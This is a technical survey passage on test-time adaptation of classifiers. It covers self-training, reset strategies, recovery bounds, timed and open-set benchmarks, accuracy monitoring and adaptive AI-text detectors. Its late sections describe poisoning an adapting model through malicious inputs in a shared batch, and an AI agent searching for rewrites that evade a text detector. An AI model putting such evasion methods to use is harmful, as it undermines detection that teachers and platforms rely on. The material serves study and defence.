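One experiment used MNIST digits. The labelled digits were rotated by 0–5°, the target digits by 55–60°, and the unlabelled ones in between by gradually increasing angles. Each digit appeared at only one angle, so the network could not track individual images. In a second experiment, the network classified school portraits by gender. The labelled photographs were from 1905–1935 and the target photographs from 1969–1973.

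| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third method used the intermediate images but ignored their order. It first labelled all of them with the source classifier, which is unreliable at large angles, so many wrong labels entered the training set at once.

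Gradually changing the proportions of source and target data doesn't help either. Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate digits with twenty mixtures of source and target digits, raising the target share by 5 percentage points each time. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5% accuracy. Although successive mixtures were nearly the same, none contained digits at intermediate angles, so the network still had to handle a rotation of about 55° in one step.

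### How errors grow along the path

The theory therefore measures a step by the largest distance that any input has to move, $\rho$. For linear classifiers with weights of length at most $R$, Kumar and colleagues prove that one round of self-training on $n$ inputs gives a loss of at most

$$L_{t}\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{t-1}+L^*_t+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

$L^*_t$ is the lowest loss any allowed classifier can reach on the new data. The loss is at least as large as the error rate, because it also penalizes correct predictions that are too close to the boundary. The theorem requires fixed class frequencies and steps smaller than $1/R$, the target margin between the classifier's boundary and the data.

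If every step is half the margin, the loss can quadruple each time. With unlimited data and an initial loss of 0.1%, the bound passes 100% after five steps, though the digit result is far better than this worst case. Kumar and colleagues construct an example where the loss does grow exponentially, doubling every two steps. They also prove that errors need not build up if each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the steps are small compared with the distance between the clouds, and the first classifier is good enough.

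Self-training also requires something besides the labels to change the classifier, because its predictions already match the labels it produced. Regularization does this by favouring a boundary with a wide margin on the new data. In a second run on the digits, accuracy was 83.8% with regularization and 45.8% without it. Replacing the definite labels with the network's predicted probabilities gave 44.1%, because a network can match its own probabilities without changing.

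### Averaging and partial restoration

A deployed system usually faces a series of shifts, with no final target distribution. A car may drive through rain, enter a tunnel, and come out into bright sun. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) describes two dangers of continuing to update the network as conditions change. Wrong pseudo-labels train the network to make more mistakes, and the network gradually forgets what it learned from the source data, so it may do worse than before when ordinary conditions return.

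Their method, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher:

1. The teacher predicts the labels of the new batch. For an image on which the original network has low confidence, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered copies.
2. The student takes a gradient step towards these predictions, which can change all its weights.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, $\theta'\leftarrow0.999\,\theta'+0.001\,\theta$.
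4. A random 0.1% of the student's weights return to their original values.

Averaging reduces the effect of any single bad update, but it doesn't keep the teacher close to the original network. After $n$ steps, the original weights make up $0.999^n$ of the average, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. Restoration returns each weight to its original value about once every 1,000 steps, but most of the other weights will have changed by then.

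### Resetting the whole network

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found in *RDumb* that these protections fail on longer streams. The usual test joins the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images. Their benchmark, CCC, uses 7.5 million images, each with two corruptions, and over the stream one corruption grows stronger as the other fades. They adjusted the severities to keep an unadapted ResNet-50 at about 34%, 17% or 2% accuracy throughout, so that a drop in an adapted model's accuracy would not simply reflect harder images.

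They also tested RDumb, a simple alternative that minimizes entropy with EATA's filters and resets the whole network to its original weights every 1,000 batches.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Test-batch statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
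| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA looked safe on the shorter stream but did worse than no adaptation on all three levels of CCC. Re-estimating the normalization statistics for each batch, with nothing carried over from the last, beat both Tent and CoTTA on CCC. EATA came close to RDumb on this network, but on a vision transformer at the medium level it reached 38.5%, below both the unadapted network (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%).

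### Deciding when to reset and what to keep

Resetting on a fixed schedule discards useful learning along with the errors. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when predictions become unusually concentrated. Their method, ASR, averages the network's raw class scores over a batch, converts the averages to probabilities $\hat p_k$, and computes

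$$C_t=\sum_k\hat p_k\log\hat p_k.$$

$C_t$ is the negative of the entropy, so it rises towards zero as the predictions concentrate in a few classes. When $C_t$ exceeds its running average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, which wrong labels tend to damage first. The further $C_t$ is above the average, the more layers ASR resets. A penalty also pulls important weights back towards values they had before earlier resets.

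On the hardest level of CCC, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% alone, 15.4% with a full reset every 1,000 batches and 22.2% with ASR. On the two easier levels, the full resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy, while ASR raised it by about 2 points. The timing and the extent of the resets both mattered. On one subset of the hardest streams, ASR's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 17.2% with a fixed schedule, and to 16.0% when every reset covered all the layers.

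A batch whose samples come from only a few classes also raises $C_t$, and ASR cannot distinguish this from the start of a collapse. Lim and colleagues argue that an unnecessary reset does little harm, because such a batch would have produced a misleading update anyway. In one test, lowering the threshold so that ASR reset more often improved accuracy. *RDumb++* (2026) also replaces the fixed schedule with full or partial resets that are triggered when the predictions deviate significantly from their recent pattern.

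Another option is to freeze the teacher. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested four methods with averaged teachers on CCC and on four other streams repeated 20 times. Accuracy fell at least a point below the unadapted network's in 21 of 40 cases, compared with 3 when the teacher was frozen. The student can still improve on a frozen teacher because it learns to give consistent answers for differently altered copies of an image.

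The frozen teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. On repeated ImageNet-C with batches of 64, it reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. At this batch size, RDumb had the best average accuracy across the five streams, 53.3%, compared with 50.4% for the best method with a frozen teacher. With batches of 10, that method averaged 48.8% and RDumb averaged 46.2%.

### Streams of similar images

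Video adds another difficulty because a camera may show the same few objects for minutes. This distorts the batch statistics and can also make entropy minimization push the decision boundary past classes that are temporarily absent. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) found that Tent, with settings chosen under one set of conditions, could be up to 66 points less accurate under another than the unadapted network. Entropy kept falling even as the network collapsed, so tracking it would not have revealed the failure.

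Their method, LAME, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its output probabilities. If $q_i$ is the network's prediction for image $i$ and $w_{ij}$ measures how similar the features of images $i$ and $j$ are, LAME looks for adjusted predictions $z_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,z_i^{\top}z_j.$$

The first term keeps each prediction close to the network's, and the second is lower when similar images have the same label. To lower this objective, LAME repeatedly multiplies each class probability by $\exp\big(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\big)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a video frame gets 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", while two similar frames, each with $w=1$, get 90% for "dog". One update raises the first frame's probability of "dog" to 77%.

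LAME cannot damage the network, and it takes about half the time and memory of methods that update weights. But it learns nothing from one batch to the next. It also depends on the network still giving images of the same class similar features and labeling most of them correctly. In a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, only about two of the 2,016 pairs share a class, so LAME has little information to use.

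ROID instead uses the correlation as information about which classes are currently common. As *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) explains, it averages the predictions in a batch to get an estimate $\hat p$ of the class frequencies, then smooths it:

$$\bar p=\frac{\hat p+\gamma}{1+\gamma K}.$$

With $K=10$ classes and $\gamma=0.1$, estimates of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others become 50.5% and 5.5%. ROID can then favour the common class without ruling out the others.

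NOTE and RoTTA keep updating the network but are designed to give it more balanced data. NOTE computes statistics from individual images and stores a small set of past inputs with roughly equal numbers from each predicted class. It trains on this set instead of the latest batch. RoTTA keeps a similar memory that favours recent and confident inputs, updates its normalization statistics slowly and uses an averaged teacher. Both methods need reasonably accurate predictions, because they can't balance the stored inputs by class if the network assigns every image to the same class.

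A method that handles correlated images can still become unstable over a long stream. In Lim and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, RoTTA scored 29.1% on shuffled images and 29.7% on correlated ones. On the easiest level of CCC, it scored 2.3%, compared with 33.9% for the unadapted network. Most other methods also scored about the same on shuffled and correlated images, so the correlation in the ImageNet-C test was probably mild.

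### How long recovery takes

If conditions keep changing, how quickly a network recovers from each shift matters as much as its eventual accuracy. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery complexity, $\tau$, as the number of batches after a shift until the probability of an excess loss above $\epsilon$ falls to $\delta$ or less and stays there. The excess is measured against the nearby weights that minimize the proxy loss, so a network can recover without reaching the best possible accuracy.

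The result depends on how well the gradient of the proxy loss $\psi$ agrees with the gradient of the task loss $\ell$, which requires labels. Zhou and colleagues assume that, for all weights near the starting point,

$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle\ \ge\ \alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2-\zeta,$$

where $\alpha>0$ is the alignment and $\zeta\ge0$ is the bias. If $\alpha=0.2$ and $\zeta=0$, a small step on the proxy loss lowers the task loss by at least a fifth as much as an equal step on the task loss itself. Sun and colleagues' theorem on test-time training used a similar condition for a single step, whereas this one covers the whole recovery.

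For batches of $B$ inputs, a factor $C_\phi$ for correlation and a shift of size at most $\Delta$, the bounds are

$$\tau\ge\Omega\!\left(\frac{C_\phi}{B}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha\big(\sqrt{\zeta+2\alpha\epsilon}+\sqrt{\zeta}\big)^2}\right),\qquad
\tau\le O\!\left(\frac{C_\phi}{B\,\alpha^2\epsilon}\log\frac{\Delta+\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right).$$

$\Omega$ and $O$ leave out constant factors. The lower bound applies to any method that learns only from noisy proxy gradients, if shifts can be large enough to require adaptation. The upper bound holds for ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size and a small enough bias.

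When $\zeta=0$, the lower bound becomes $C_\phi/(B\alpha^2\epsilon)$, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm. Halving the alignment therefore makes recovery take about four times as long. The useful part of each gradient is half as strong while the noise is unchanged, so averaging out the noise takes four times as much data. In a one-dimensional simulation, recovery took 19 steps with $\alpha=0.2$, 77 with 0.1 and 322 with 0.05.

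Bias creates an error that does not shrink with time. The network stops learning at the minimum of the proxy loss, because the gradient there is zero. The alignment condition then guarantees only that $\|\nabla\ell\|^2\le\zeta/\alpha$. If $\mu$ measures how quickly the task loss gets steeper away from its minimum, the task loss at that point can be as much as $\zeta/(2\alpha\mu)$ above the lowest value nearby. The same term appears in the calculation of the upper bound.

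These results apply only to smooth losses and weights that stay near their starting values. A method can avoid the lower bound if it has other information, such as an anchor or a few labels. It can also correct the inputs or outputs without following a proxy gradient, as LAME does.

Zhou and colleagues also bound the share of time that a network spends above the target loss. For a stream of $T$ batches with $K$ abrupt shifts, it is at most

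$$\delta+\frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}.$$

With 10,000 batches, 19 shifts, a recovery time of 50 batches and $\delta=5\%$, the share is at most 15%. With 199 shifts, the bound is 105%, which guarantees nothing. For gradual changes, the theorem approximates the path by a series of small jumps and allows some extra loss for the approximation.

### When correlation reverses the update

Correlated inputs slow recovery because each one adds less new information. Zhou and colleagues assume that the dependence between inputs $i$ places apart is at most $\varrho^i$, and derive

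$$C_\phi=1+\frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}}.$$

If the decay parameter $\varrho$ is 0.25, its square root is 0.5 and $C_\phi=1+2/0.5=5$. A batch of 64 then counts as only $64/5=12.8$ independent inputs, and recovery takes about five times as many batches. This is a worst-case estimate based on an upper bound on the gradient's variance, so a real batch may count as more than 12.8 independent inputs.

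The formula treats correlation as extra noise and leaves the alignment unchanged. In experiments, strong correlation reduced the alignment as well. Zhou and colleagues ran Tent on ImageNet-C and used the labels to measure the alignment between the entropy gradient and the gradient of the ordinary training loss. A smaller Dirichlet parameter means that images of the same class arrive closer together:

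| Dirichlet parameter | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy | Corruptions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.171 | +14.7 points | 15 of 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.157 | +13.7 points | 15 of 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.090 | +3.6 points | 12 of 15 |
| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.7 points | 0 of 15 |

In the last row, the average entropy step increased the task loss, and Tent collapsed. More batches would not help, since the updates themselves do harm. Part of the drop may come from re-estimating normalization statistics on batches dominated by one class.

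The sign of the alignment predicted Tent's effect better than its size did. On shuffled data, Tent gained 14.1 points on CIFAR-100-C, where the alignment was 0.705, and 23.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, where it was only 0.066. Measuring the alignment requires test labels, so a deployed system cannot check the sign before it updates.

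## Results under realistic and hostile conditions

Many published tests are easier than deployment. Researchers often use test labels to choose settings, pause the data stream while the network adapts, and include only classes the network was trained on. Removing any of these advantages usually lowers the scores and can change which method does best.

### Comparisons under common rules

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested nine methods under the same conditions. Results depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which are hard to choose because each update changes the network that processes the next batch. Results also depended on the quality of the starting network. Even with the best settings, no method handled every common type of shift.

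*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) had already reported that well-tuned simple methods can match sophisticated ones. It recommended testing on the most robust network available, since a practitioner would start with that network.

Another advantage in the usual tests is unlimited time. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, used a stream that delivers batches as fast as an unadapted ResNet-50 can classify them. A method that takes $k$ times as long can adapt to only one batch in $k$, and the latest version of the network classifies the others without adapting. Tent takes about 3 times as long, MEMO 54 times and the diffusion method DDA 810 times. These are the error rates on ImageNet-C at full severity:

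| Method | Stream waits | Stream does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |
| CoTTA | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |

EATA stays in first place because it skips many inputs with little computation. SAR falls from second to fourth, and DDA loses its whole benefit. RoTTA is designed for correlated streams, and on such a stream of CIFAR-10-C images its error was 26.5% when the stream paused for it to finish adapting. Without the pauses, its error was 49.0%, worse than the unadapted network's 43.5%.

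When Alfarra and colleagues joined all the corruptions into one stream without resets, methods that do not filter their inputs did better when they skipped some batches, presumably because fewer updates did less damage.

This test is still generous to slow methods, because a second copy of the network classifies the missed batches at no cost. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, count a missed batch as lost and set deadlines in milliseconds. The score is

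$$U=\alpha\,\bar a,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of batches the system answers and $\bar a$ is its accuracy on them. If an unadapted network keeps up with the stream and scores 18%, a method that misses half the batches needs more than 36% on the rest to beat it. In other scenarios, late answers gradually lose value, or the system has a fixed total budget for adaptation.

Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods on ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions under sixteen time limits, for a total of 240 timed comparisons. CMF, a method from 2024, won most often when time was unlimited but lost 211 of the 240 timed comparisons. No other method won consistently across corruptions and time limits.

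### Natural shifts and mixed streams

The gains are smaller when the shift is not an artificial corruption. In Alfarra and colleagues' tests with no time limit, EATA reduced the error by 30 points on ImageNet-C but by only 8 points (from 63.8% to 55.7%) on ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings and other renditions. SHOT raised the error on ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 70.3%.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*, tested several methods on streams that mix different kinds of shift within each batch. Their "potpourri" benchmark combines ImageNet-C with ImageNet-R, black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. "Potpourri+" adds ordinary ImageNet photographs, to check whether the network still recognizes them. With ViT-B/16, the accuracies were:

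| Method | ImageNet-C, mixed | Potpourri | Potpourri+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | 54.2% | 55.9% |
| SAR | 60.8% | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| Tent | 63.2% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| DeYO | 64.0% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| EATA | 64.3% | 62.0% | 63.2% |
| MGTTA | 66.2% | 63.0% | 64.4% |
| MoETTA | 67.2% | 65.1% | 66.2% |

Potpourri lowers the earlier methods' scores by 2 to 3 points in this table, but it also lowers the unadapted network's score by 1.3 points. The drop is small partly because ImageNet-C still supplies about 89% of the images. Mixing the corruptions lowers accuracy more. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier result of 71.3% accuracy with one type of shift at a time and 65.9% with a mixture.

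Mixtures of corruptions are harder because a single set of weights has to be a compromise between the changes that suit each corruption. When Tent was run on each corruption separately, the resulting weight changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.69, and for one corruption the similarity to some of the others was close to zero.

MoETTA gives each layer normalization several alternative sets of scales and shifts, called experts. A small router selects one expert for each image and adds that expert's values to the original ones, which stay frozen. An extra loss term encourages the router to use all the experts. Without that term, average accuracy over the three benchmarks fell from 66.2% to 21.3%, far below the unadapted network's accuracy. MoETTA takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary classification, compared with 2.3 times for Tent.

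A larger network did not always raise the scores, and some methods still collapsed. With ViT-L/16, which has 304 million parameters, MoETTA reached 64.4% on potpourri and 68.0% on potpourri+, while the unadapted network scored 59.8% and 61.2%. EATA scored 1.4% on potpourri+. BECoTTA, which also uses experts, scored 66.0% on potpourri+ but 1.5% on potpourri.

### Inputs from unknown classes

Niu and colleagues note that real shifts often change the mix of labels as well as the appearance of the inputs. The extreme case is a new class, such as a species that a wildlife camera's classifier never saw in training. The system should reject such an input, usually by rejecting any prediction that is too uncertain. Entropy minimization works against this because it also makes the network more certain about unfamiliar inputs.

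Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured the conflict. Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10-C and half from corrupted photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes. The system rejected an input if the entropy of its prediction was above a threshold. They set the threshold to maximize the average of two rates: the share of known inputs that the system accepted and classified correctly, and the share of unknown inputs that it rejected.

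| Method | Known classes, nothing rejected | Known classes, with rejection | Unknown inputs rejected | Average with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoTTA | 86.2% | 73.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.2% | 59.8% | 65.0% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 69.4% | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 66.1% | 78.5% | 72.3% |
| UniEnt | 84.7% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 77.4% |

SoTTA, OSTTA and UniEnt are designed for streams with unknown classes. SoTTA learns only from confident predictions, and OSTTA skips inputs on which the model's confidence falls after an update. UniEnt lowers the entropy of predictions on inputs that seem familiar and raises it on the rest. UniEnt rejects the most inputs from unknown classes, but rejection also lowers its accuracy on the known classes by 19 points.

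AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is here the probability that a random known input gets a more confident prediction than a random unknown one, so guessing scores 50%. The unadapted network scored 77.9%, Tent 70.0% and UniEnt 87.2%. Tent therefore made unknown inputs harder to detect, although it improved accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3%.

Part of the problem is that a classifier's probabilities normally have to add up to 1, so some class must get a share even if none fits. Li and Shelhamer instead gave each class a separate probability, so all of them can be low. This raised Tent's AUROC to 83.0% and lowered accuracy on the known classes by only 0.2 points. The benefit in practice depended on the rejection rule. The average score rose from 62.0% to 74.8% with a threshold on the highest probability, but fell from 65.0% to 61.4% with a threshold on entropy.

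Rejection failed almost completely in a larger test. Li and Shelhamer mixed ImageNet-C with corrupted pictures from ImageNet-O, which shows unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. With equal numbers of both, every method they ran on a ResNet-50 had an AUROC between 41% and 52%, where 50% is chance. ImageNet-O is hard for this network because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 confidently put in the wrong class. A vision transformer adapted with SAR reached 68.5%.

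Unknown inputs also reduce accuracy on the known classes because the network learns from them. When their share of each batch rose from 25% to 75%, OSTTA's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 35.0%, and SAR's fell from 29.6% to 18.4% on a ResNet-50 with batch normalization. On the vision transformer, SAR's accuracy stayed between 53% and 56%.

A method's rank on one dataset does not reliably predict its rank on another. SoTTA had the lowest AUROC on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers (68.1%), but the highest on ImageNet-R with ImageNet-O (78.0%), where UniEnt scored 39.2%. Newer methods for unknown classes include those in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) and *Beyond Domain Alignment* (2026).

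### Choosing settings without labels

Before deployment, a developer has to choose a learning rate, a filter threshold and a stopping rule. Choosing the settings that give the lowest proxy loss requires no labels, but if the loss is entropy, it can favour settings that make the model collapse.

The safe range can be narrow. Fan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method on mixed corruptions:

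| Method | Good learning rate | Accuracy | Higher learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0.0005 | 63.1% | 0.001 | 53.6% |
| DeYO | 0.00005 | 63.9% | 0.0005 | 34.1% |
| BECoTTA | 0.00001 | 61.6% | 0.00002 | 46.2% |
| SAR | 0.0005 | 60.8% | 0.0012 | 60.7% |

Doubling the learning rate was enough to push Tent or BECoTTA below the unadapted network's 55.5%. SAR gained less, but its score hardly depended on the learning rate. The learning-rate search used the labels of the test mixture, so a deployed system may not reach the scores in the MoETTA comparison.

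*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) tested rules for choosing adaptation settings without labels. Some worked well on CIFAR-10-C. On OfficeHome, which has natural differences in style, even the best settings chosen with labels gained only 2 or 3 points over no adaptation. The label-free rules failed to select the unadapted network when adaptation did harm.

Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, found that rules for choosing an adaptation method's settings without labels worked reasonably well in most cases. The only rules that worked consistently used either a few labelled test inputs or the source data. Only one method tolerated poorly chosen settings, and it reset the network to its original weights at every step.

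A few labels are enough to detect a collapse but not to choose between two good settings. If a network's true accuracy is 60%, an estimate from 100 labelled inputs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/100}\approx4.9\text{ points}.$$

A 2-point gain in accuracy would be hard to detect, unlike a fall to 10%, because the standard error is 1.5 points even with 1,000 labels. Comparing both settings on the same inputs helps somewhat, because the two measurements then share much of their random error.

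Another approach is to tune on shifts other than the test shifts. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* recommends using ImageNet-C's extra corruptions for this. Li and Shelhamer chose their rejection thresholds this way and got the same thresholds as when they used the test corruptions. This result is encouraging for similar corruptions but gives little assurance about shifts unlike any in the tuning set.

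### Estimating accuracy and raising an alarm

An adapting system would be safer if it could estimate its own accuracy. One approach measures how often pairs of networks agree on source and target data, which requires no labels. For many shifts, plotting the networks' target accuracies against their source accuracies gives points close to a straight line (after a rescaling), and the agreement rates plotted the same way fall close to the same line. A system can then fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from a known source accuracy.

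These relationships are weak for some shifts, but *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports that adaptation strengthens them. However, the method needs several networks and labelled source data, and agreement can be misleading because two networks that have collapsed to predicting the same class agree on every input.

An alarm only has to detect that something has gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues list earlier work on shift detectors with "anytime-valid" guarantees, which limit the chance of a false alarm however long the detector runs. One way to build such a detector is to place imaginary bets. Let $u_i$ be the rank of input $i$'s entropy among stored source entropies, from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, the ranks are uniform and average one half. The detector starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each input:

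$$M_t=M_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t(u_t-\tfrac12)\big).$$

The method chooses the stake $\lambda_t$, between −2 and 2, before it receives the input. For independent inputs from the source distribution, the bets are fair, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If entropy rises so that every rank is 0.8, a stake of 1 increases the wealth by 30% per input, and the wealth passes 20 after 12 inputs.

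This alarm detects a change in entropy, which may be harmless. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) addresses the more useful question of when the network's expected error has become too high. Without labels, any such monitor relies on an assumed link between error and what it can measure. It could not detect a swap of two equally common classes that leaves the input distribution unchanged, but checking a few labels would reveal the swap.

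### Test data chosen by an adversary

A frozen classifier normally processes each input separately, so an attacker can affect only the answers to the inputs he submits. If the classifier adapts at test time, his inputs can also affect the answers to other people's inputs.

Batch statistics are one way that inputs in a batch affect each other. Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs have values in some channel that are $D$ higher than the rest. The batch mean then rises by $qD$, so normalization lowers the other inputs' values in that channel, even though nobody altered them. With $q=5\%$ and $D$ equal to four standard deviations, the mean moves by a fifth of a standard deviation. The variance changes as well, and later layers can amplify both effects.

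Weight updates are the other connection. The gradient averages over the batch, and the new weights then affect later inputs until the system resets.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) showed that malicious inputs making up a small share of a batch can cause an adapting network to misclassify the unaltered inputs. The attack was highly effective against six adaptation methods on several benchmarks.

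How dangerous this is in practice depends on what the attacker knows and controls. Someone who knows the network's weights and the other inputs in the batch can work out the effect of their own inputs in advance. An ordinary user of an online service usually knows neither, and may not control which inputs share their batch. Experiments with a fully informed attacker are useful as a worst case, but they may overstate the risk to a particular service.

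Wu and colleagues also examined two countermeasures and describe a trade-off between security and usefulness. The same trade-off applies to several general defences:

- Giving the stored statistics a weight $w$ reduces the attacker's effect on the mean to $(1-w)qD$, but it weakens the correction of a real shift by the same factor.
- Adapting to each input separately and then resetting removes the connection altogether. MEMO and DDA can work this way, but they are the slowest methods in Alfarra and colleagues' comparison.
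- Resetting after every batch stops an attack from affecting later batches, but it also discards what the network has learned and does not protect the current batch.
- Filtering can exclude suspicious inputs, but existing filters are unreliable. In Li and Shelhamer's tests, SAR's own filter excluded only 9% of the house numbers and UniEnt's excluded 77%, although nobody had designed those images to get past a filter.

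Layer normalization removes the connection through batch statistics, but any weights that the system updates still connect the inputs.

### Text detectors that adapt to disguised writing

An adversary may also only want to avoid detection. This is a constant problem for detectors of AI-generated text, because writers can rewrite a passage until a detector accepts it. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) proposes that the detector keep learning from the text people submit.

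The method relies on disguised texts resembling one another, since many writers use the same language models and rewriting tools. One passage may look human, but a large batch can contain a distinct cluster of similar passages. The detector also keeps a collection of text that is known to be human. Let $H$ be the distribution of human text and $U$ the unlabelled mixture of submissions. The ideal detector $f$ solves

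$$\min_f\ \mathbb{P}_U\big(f(X)=\text{human}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_H\big(f(X)=\text{human}\big)=1.$$

Suppose humans wrote 60% of the submissions. These submissions come from the same distribution as the known human text, so the constraint forces the detector to accept them. The detector must therefore accept at least 60% of all submissions, and it can reach that minimum only by flagging all the AI text. This also works for disguised text if some available classifier can separate it from human writing.

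In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate what share of the submissions is human.
2. Set aside that share of the submissions, choosing those that look most human, and train the detector to distinguish the remaining ones from the known human text.

Ren and colleagues compared a fixed detector of machine-rewritten text with one that adapts at test time, mainly on sentences from scientific abstracts and language-model rewrites of them. In each of three rounds, an AI agent searched for rewriting instructions that would produce text the latest detector would miss. The fixed detector received labelled examples of the new text only after each round, while the adapting detector could use unlabelled examples during the round.

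| Test | Fixed detector | Adapting detector |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised AI text detected, first round | 27.0% (Pangram) | 93.3% |
| Disguised AI text detected, third round | 49.2% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy, third round | 69.3% | 94.4% |

Pangram, a commercial detector, found 96.0% of undisguised AI text. Comparing it with the adapting detector is not entirely fair, because Pangram judged whole abstracts and the researchers could not retrain it. The third-round comparison is fairer, since both detectors used the same kind of network. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on human and AI text, so a detector cannot score well by flagging everything. In the MIT News article *Helping AI text detectors keep up with changing conditions*, Zewe (2026) gives the 93% figure as accuracy, but it is the share of disguised AI text that the detector found.

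New language models cause a similar problem without any deliberate disguise. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts that Ren and colleagues generated with it. Pangram's own tests at the time showed a detection rate of 99.5%, perhaps because they used different prompts or longer texts. An updated version of Pangram in May did much better in Ren and colleagues' tests.

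The tests have some limits. Ren and colleagues kept the detector's unlabelled batch fixed while the agent searched for a disguise, then added the disguised text to it before measuring the final accuracy. They argue that a constantly changing detector would be even harder to evade. The agent tried only to get its own text accepted, not to corrupt the detector's updates as Wu and colleagues' attack does. The method also needs a batch of submissions, so a teacher with a single essay would have to rely on a service that receives many.

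The method also assumes that human writing stays the same. To test what happens when it changes, Ren and colleagues trained a fixed detector on human text from 2010. It correctly recognized 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% of those from 2020, so it misclassified more human writing as AI text. They then reversed the method, using known AI text as the stable class and treating the submissions as a mixture. The adapting detector's recognition rate for human sentences fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%, but this version was worse at detecting AI text.

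If human and AI writing both change, neither version has a stable class to rely on. Collecting new human text is expensive, because almost anything written since 2022 might contain AI text. The two kinds of writing may also become more alike. If $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, then every detector satisfies

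$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

At a distance of 0.2, no detector can exceed 60%, however it adapts.
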